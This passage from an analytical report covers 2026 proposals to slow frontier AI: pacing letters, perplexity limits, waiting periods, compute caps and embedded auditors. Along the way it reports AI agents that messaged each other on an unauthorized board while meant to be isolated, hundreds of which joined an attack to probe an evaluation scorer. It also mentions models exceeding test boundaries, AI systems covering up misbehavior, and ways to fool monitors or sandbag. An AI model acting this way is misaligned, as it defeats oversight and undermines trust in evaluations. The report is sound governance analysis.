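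Keeping a short pause may also reveal little about how a company would behave when much more was at stake. The LessWrong commenter Afterimage expects Amodei not to fake a pause unless superintelligence is less than a few months away, because a company that faked one earlier would lose trust for a very small gain. If so, a company that intends to cheat when superintelligence is close has good reason to behave well now, and its record in 2026 would look the same as an honest company's.

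## Proposals of 2026 to slow development and limit capability

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each independently decided when to stop and restart work. Over the same months, their leaders and staff proposed ways to slow the whole industry. None of these proposals has become an agreement, but some are specific enough to test.

### The employees' letter

The 1,386 employees who have signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, so that the option exists if the world needs it. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who has talked to many of them, says they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's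 support, but don't want a pause.

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the launch-day list of signatories, has 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* compares these counts with LinkedIn headcounts and finds that roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. This small minority included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, but SpaceX was notably absent.

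The signers want different things. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer that the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI as saying that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. If automated research would otherwise make progress ten times as fast as now, slowing it to three times today's rate would count as pacing in Ball's sense.

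Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, calls the letter decent but too soft. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi also prefers that wording, but thinks many people would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

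In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits that might never arrive. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. This definition is a useful start because it separates pacing from general caution, but someone still has to choose the level and the date.

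In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan say the letter makes three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response. There is some support for the first claim in METR's findings at Anthropic, and for the second in the Hugging Face attack. The third depends on whether a workable mechanism exists, and the signers don't propose one.

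### Amodei's three steps and the replies

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic took the first step alone, but the second requires its rivals to take part. Amodei expects some forms of the second step to need government support because of legal obstacles. Since passing laws takes time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

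Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass would come at least a year too late.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession than slowing research, since companies could still use the new capabilities internally.

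In July, Hassabis had already proposed an industry body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need one. By September 14, President Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. His opposition was a serious obstacle to the second step, which may be impossible without the government's help.

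Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lawyers probably wanted to avoid a promise that shareholders could sue over. Even so, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had little reason to treat the September essay as a commitment.

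### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for common standards. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limit would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI argues that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding.

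The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Researchers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman said this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that a successor to this kind of monitoring could be the condition for passing the first threshold.

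OpenAI hasn't said what would count as success. An auditor could test the developer's monitors by training models to secretly sabotage some of their tasks, then measuring how many cases the monitors catch. The auditor would also need to count false alarms, since a monitor could catch every case by flagging everything. The monitors might do badly, as the testers did in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging study. A demanding test might therefore keep the first limit in place for a long time, which would give developers a strong reason to argue for an easier test.

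Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. NDTV Profit reports that Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

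OpenAI's leaders suggested an earlier version of this idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. They also expected an international authority to inspect the most advanced projects. The 2026 proposal has no such authority, and it replaces the yearly rate with a ceiling that rises when developers meet a condition. Its main advance is a possible measure of capability.

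### What perplexity can and can't measure

To measure a model's perplexity, researchers run it through a text that it hasn't seen in training. They divide the text into tokens. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the researchers record the probability p that it gave to the correct one. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token given preceding text)).

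A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Pretraining reduces this same quantity. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

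| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but possibly transformative |

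In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that ordinary tests go out of date as models master them, while perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2. A developer bound by an agreement can also measure perplexity during pretraining and stop at the agreed limit, without first having to find out what the model can do. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration may come from using computing power more efficiently.

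But two companies can't compare their scores directly, because their models may divide the same text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss (the sum of −ln p) of 600 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, on a text of 1,000 bytes. The first model's tokenizer divides the text into 250 tokens, so its average loss is 2.4 and its perplexity is 11.0. The second model's tokenizer divides it into 200 longer tokens, so its average loss is 3 and its perplexity is 20.1. The second model looks far worse, although both predicted the text equally well.

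Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes removes this difference. Both models score 600/(1,000 × ln 2), or 0.87 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that laboratories may need to report this figure instead. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. This result can be compared directly with OpenAI's only because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman calls the access to OpenAI's text a special case.

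Using bits per byte still leaves open the choice of test text. OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code, and a model trained on a lot of code will do better on that than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. The score also improves without any gain in ability if the test text leaks into the training data. If a tenth of the test leaks and the model's average loss on that part falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its overall log-perplexity drops from 0.80 to 0.73, which is more than the gap between the mathematics model and 0.8.

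A limit on capability gives a developer a reason to make its models appear less capable than they are. The developer could leave some kinds of code out of pretraining so that a model scores badly on the test, then train the model on that code later. A shared auditor could make this harder by keeping several test texts secret and running them on every member's models at each stage of training.

The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is still that perplexity doesn't measure gains from later training or from tools such as web search. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict more now, but later training could again become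 the main source of gains.

Pachocki also acknowledges that equal improvements in log-perplexity could represent very different gains in intelligence. No model can reach a score of 0, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.6 on OpenAI's text, going from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the remaining error. If it is 0.4, the same improvement removes only a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this limit.

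Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS.

Perplexity is also a poor fit for OpenAI's first principle. The company wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, but perplexity only compares models with each other. A score of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model is twice or ten times as capable as a person. Developers would have to use other tests to link scores to human performance, and those tests keep going out of date.

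Perplexity would work better as a trigger for outside evaluation than as a limit on its own. Members could agree to an outside evaluation whenever a model sets a new record in perplexity or a finished model shows a large gain on agreed tests, which would catch progress in both pretraining and later training. Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity, and proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses one.

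### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay appeared on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He wants legislation, on the grounds that one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. His law would apply only to frontier companies and would have five parts, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

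1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers in biology, cyberattack, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
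3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

This would be binding in a way OpenAI's proposal isn't, because a company couldn't overrule the regulator. It would also cover training and internal use. But Amodei leaves the thresholds in the fifth principle to a qualified agency and doesn't suggest any values, so neither company has said which model would be too capable to train.

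thezvi supports the first two principles but doubts that they would have much force. The large companies already test their models, so a duty to test changes little unless bad results have consequences. He also can't see how to specify a risk report that a company like Meta or xAI would find hard to game. The power to block a model partly answers him, provided the regulator is willing to use it against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

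Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects the rules to keep newcomers out because only large companies could afford to comply. Exempting smaller developers would delay that problem until one of them reached the frontier. His concern about officials is harder to dismiss, because a regulator that can extend a wait indefinitely could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. The law would therefore need published criteria and a right of appeal.

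Anthropic's lobbying may also differ from its chief executive's essay. Amodei writes that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the company is lobbying for minimal oversight. Anthropic could have changed its position between October and November. The bills it supports in Congress will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the draft bill.

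An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but Lifland and colleagues argue that it would still slow them, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei would combine the law with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Both approaches assume that Chinese developers depend heavily on American technology, and the longer the slowdown lasted, the more reason they would have to end that dependence.

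### How much a waiting period slows development

Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build its successor. Safety work would be exempt.

Anthropic's own 14-day trial wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic can use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei admits this is much less than he wants the law to require, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

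A 90-day wait delays the next model by less than 90 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays the next model by w(1 − 1/s) days, as long as the wait ends before the developer finishes the next model. If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 90-day wait causes a delay of 15 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait causes a delay of just over two.

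The wait slows development more if each model speeds up research by more. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so that the next four models would take 180, 90, 45 and 22.5 days to build without a wait. With a wait, the developer always uses the newest model whose wait is over.

| Time to build | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 180 days | 187 days | 210 days | 225 days |
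| Second | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Third | 45 days | 52 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| Fourth | 22.5 days | 29.5 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| All four | 337.5 days | 365.5 days | 450 days | 495 days |

In the first row, the developer works at half speed during the 90-day wait, completing work that would take 45 days with the new model. The remaining work takes 135 days with the new model, for a total of 225 days. The wait adds 25% to the time for the first model and doubles the time for the third and fourth. This is useful because it slows development most when development is fastest. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds 4% to the time for the first model and 31% for the fourth.

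However, the wait doesn't guarantee people 90 days to study each model before the next one exists. The developer uses an older model to finish the fourth in 45 days, before the wait on the third is over. To guarantee 90 days, the law would have to stop all capability research during the wait. The four models would then take 697.5 days, more than twice as long as with no wait, and companies would oppose the law much more strongly. The agency's power to extend the wait is a compromise, though the agency would have to notice the acceleration in time.

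The rule also needs a definition of "much more capable". If each model is 5% better than the last, it might not count as much more capable, but after ten such steps the newest would be 63% better than the first. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a full wait. They would also have to stop developers from using unfinished versions of a model, since Anthropic's 14 days begin only when training ends.

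The safety exemption is harder to police, because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure would be tempted to call almost anything safety research. An embedded evaluator could review the doubtful cases so that rivals would not have to trust the company's own labels.

A company that waits alone also gives its competitors an advantage. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. A two-week wait is short enough for Anthropic to adopt alone, especially while each model speeds up research only modestly. A 90-day wait would be hard to sustain unless Google and OpenAI also adopted it, which is a good reason to require it by law or contract.

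### Caps on computing power and a ban

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, but the draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 uses a cap. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times that by outside estimates, so the treaty would rule out new models of that scale.

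A cap on training computation is easier to verify than a capability threshold, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing a training run used, whereas a model may recognise the tests that measure its capabilities. A cap also applies before training starts, so a developer can know that a model is forbidden without building it. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a run at the cap will after three years match one that would originally have needed eight times as much. The cap would have to fall over time, or the treaty would have to restrict research on better algorithms. The MIRI draft restricts this research, which makes it more effective but much more intrusive.

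Developers are very unlikely to agree among themselves to a cap that low, because it would end the business of building better models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a measure that developers could accept more easily. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then shift some of that power from research on new capabilities to serving customers and improving safety. In one example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research.

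Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the capabilities share from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by automated research, by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more lasting policy in place. A cap on the share weakens as a company grows. If the company in the example quadrupled its total computing power, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as it used for capabilities before the cap. Limiting the amount as well as the share would prevent this.

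A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research would cost companies less than a pause in which the chips sat idle, because they could still earn money from the computing they moved to customers. In the two-company game, this raises the payoff from slowing down, even if the rival doesn't. The auditor would have the hardest job, since a company could label capabilities research as customer service or safety work.

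The Statement on Superintelligence, which public figures signed in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. OpenAI also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But its proposal lets development continue up to each limit, and the standards that developers agree on determine when they may go further. The prohibition would stop development of superintelligence now, and developers could not lift it on their own judgment, individually or jointly. The two proposals would lead to the same result only if the industry's standards were as strict as a scientific consensus.

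If regulators banned only superintelligence, they would still have to decide how close developers may come to it. Pachocki concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so a developer might build superintelligence by accident. A workable ban would need a safety margin, which regulators could set by limiting capability or computing power.

Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. That objection would disappear if every relevant developer and country joined. thezvi wants him to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause, and suspects that he wouldn't, because he also cites AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. If Amodei would support a universal pause, proof that his rivals had stopped might be enough for Anthropic to stop too. Otherwise, better verification could help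 secure a slower pace, but Anthropic would have to be forced to stop.

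## Outside evaluators with access inside the companies

An outside evaluator who can only query a released model cannot tell whether the company is training another one. To check, the evaluator needs access to the company's records and staff.

### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor gets | A claim the auditor can check | A claim the auditor can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a released model | Customers can't get instructions for a nerve agent by asking in common ways | The model doesn't know the instructions |
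| A version without safeguards | The model fails to break into a test network when testers push it to | The model isn't hiding its ability |
| Reasoning traces and weights | The model wrote down no plan to cheat in a set of tests | The developer never trained the model to leave such plans out |
| Training records | The developer didn't reward the model for hiding its plans | Managers acted on the safety team's warnings |
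| Staff and internal messages | Managers saw the test results before they approved a release | The model will behave well in situations nobody has tried |

Developers add safeguards to released models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. Some testers therefore get versions with lowered safeguards, which creates another risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the boundaries of the test at two outside testing partners.

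Reasoning traces are the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A trace in which the model plans to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but a trace with no such plan is weaker evidence that there is none, because the model may do part of its reasoning without writing it down. An auditor who also has the weights can study the model's internal activity directly.

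Staff can tell an auditor which records exist and which ones matter. For its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. None of these replaces testing, because an auditor still has to run the model to find out what it does.

### Checking a pause

Suppose a company with 100,000 AI chips promises not to pretrain any model for 30 days. The auditor first needs a list of every data center the company owns or rents, and can check it against electricity bills and cloud contracts. Over 30 days, the chips could provide 72 million chip-hours. The job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, records the owner, size and running time of each job. If these records show 42 million chip-hours spent on customers, 18 million on small experiments and safety work, and 5 million idle,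 the remaining 7 million are unaccounted for.

A pretraining run on 60,000 chips for 90 days takes about 130 million chip-hours, and the missing work is at most about 5% of that. The auditor should ask about the missing work, but it is too little to have trained a secret frontier model.

False labels are harder to deal with, because a job recorded as customer service could really be training. The auditor could open a random sample of large jobs and check whether they regularly save new versions of the weights, as training jobs do. A job that only answers customers has no need to do this. If 2% of the large jobs had false labels, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

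Computing records don't cover machines missing from the list, such as a cluster run by a subsidiary or partner. Engineers would probably know about these machines but are unlikely to mention them in front of a manager. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

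The records also have to be genuine. METR's *Updates* warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. To verify a pause, the auditor would want a continuously updated copy of the scheduler's records that neither the company's staff nor its models could edit.

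### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the fullest plan for this kind of work. It proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models, since a model can do harm before its release. Auditors would examine misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

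The paper grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and recommends that the leaders move to AAL-2 soon. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

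Brundage and colleagues also set conditions for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with developers and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own criteria, and a finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, which could happen within days.

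Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if developers adopted the plan. Their view that the top two levels are out of reach for now still deserves weight, because they have more experience auditing AI companies than almost anyone and it would be more convenient for an auditor to say otherwise.

Even when nobody can rule out deception, a mediocre auditor can be enough to make an agreement to pause work in the assurance game described earlier, where a company pauses if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose the company starts out 50% sure, and the auditor clears an honest rival 95% of the time and a cheating one 40% of the time. A clean report raises the company's confidence to 70%, just above the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. If the gain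 from racing alone is 1, the penalty must be more than about 1.7, because the same auditor catches only 60% of cheats.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. They published their findings that August.

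Anthropic's tests put the models in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations. The company argued that no single team could think of every useful scenario, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but had more concerns about OpenAI's other three models. Since Anthropic published a result that favored its rival, the exercise was probably not just marketing.

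OpenAI's best-known result came from questions designed to tempt a model into making up facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company did better depends on the scoring. For example, if one hypothetical model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, and another answers 90 and gets 27 wrong, the first gives fewer false answers, but the second gives 63 correct ones against 24. Developers who want to use each other's tests as a capability threshold or a safety standard would have to agree on the scoring beforehand, even though each knows which method suits its own models.

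The exercise was near the top of the access table. Both companies tested models already on sale, and neither shared its training records, so neither learned what the other was building. The exercise was good evidence that competitors can examine each other's products, but it would not have revealed a company breaking an agreement to pause.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR got further inside OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

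Their report of August 26 describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers, a conclusion nobody could have reached by testing a released model.

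Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total. If they did nothing but read, at a minute per message, they could read about 12% of 70,000 messages. That is plenty to find a common pattern, but if only five messages revealed something important, a random 12% sample would have about an even chance of missing all five.

The team therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described in its report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The report's main findings are probably sound, since they concern the behavior of hundreds of agents, but the report is much weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

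The investigation also covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in one incident. It didn't audit OpenAI's decisions or examine the other incidents that researchers later accused OpenAI of not disclosing.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to fix this by staying inside the company. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that they verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He called them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

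The companies and the evaluators argued over publication in the following weeks. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control. But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

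Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

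Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one in the top tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where it reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to test models, though the terms were still under discussion in October.

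The extent of redaction has varied widely so far. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions and thought that publishing the passages would not have improved the public's understanding much. Anthropic redacted METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed much more heavily. METR's right to complain about redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. But readers still can't see what was removed, and a rival deciding whether to keep pausing might want the computing figures that Anthropic considers most sensitive.

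Excluding architecture could also become a problem. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the evaluators would need to understand the design to judge how well the company could still monitor the model. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, but only after internal approval, so the decision stays with the company.

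### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. It names four organizations, each with its own subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Size or length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
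| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, with a broader study of monitoring under discussion | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's own | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

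Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases the evaluator's work on trying to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. The same method could test the claim "We are not pretraining a model above level X" if OpenAI made it and opened its computing records to the evaluator.

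The evaluators still have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

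That rule could stop the employees an auditor most needs to hear from, because someone who has seen a manager ignore a warning would have to let the company know they were talking. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A fair reason for this limit is that office rumors are often wrong. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

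Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, all closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, when Altman had already promised access. The published terms support the researchers' complaint, though they may hold a grudge over losing their jobs. thezvi welcomes the four projects but says none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

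This difference matters most for a joint pause. METR's team at Anthropic could plausibly check the delay in pretraining, because the announced exclusions don't include job schedules. At OpenAI, METR will see records from one training run, and none of the announced projects covers all the other runs. If the two companies agreed to pause together, OpenAI would have more reason to trust Anthropic than Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI. thezvi thinks Anthropic has also fallen short of employee-like access, because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying even for a company with good intentions.

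### What bank examiners can do that METR can't

Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, keeps teams of examiners inside the largest national banks. A large bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do, and examiners who are there every day can notice a dangerous bet before it fails.

METR has less power over Anthropic than examiners have over a bank. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them documents or send them home, and the regulator can order it to stop a risky practice. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's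 *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, also thinks that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. But METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners, who keep most of theirs confidential.

Even powerful examiners can miss problems. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades run from its London office, although examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners and that they had failed to follow up on warning signs. Examiners can also grow too close to the people they work beside. A review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks.

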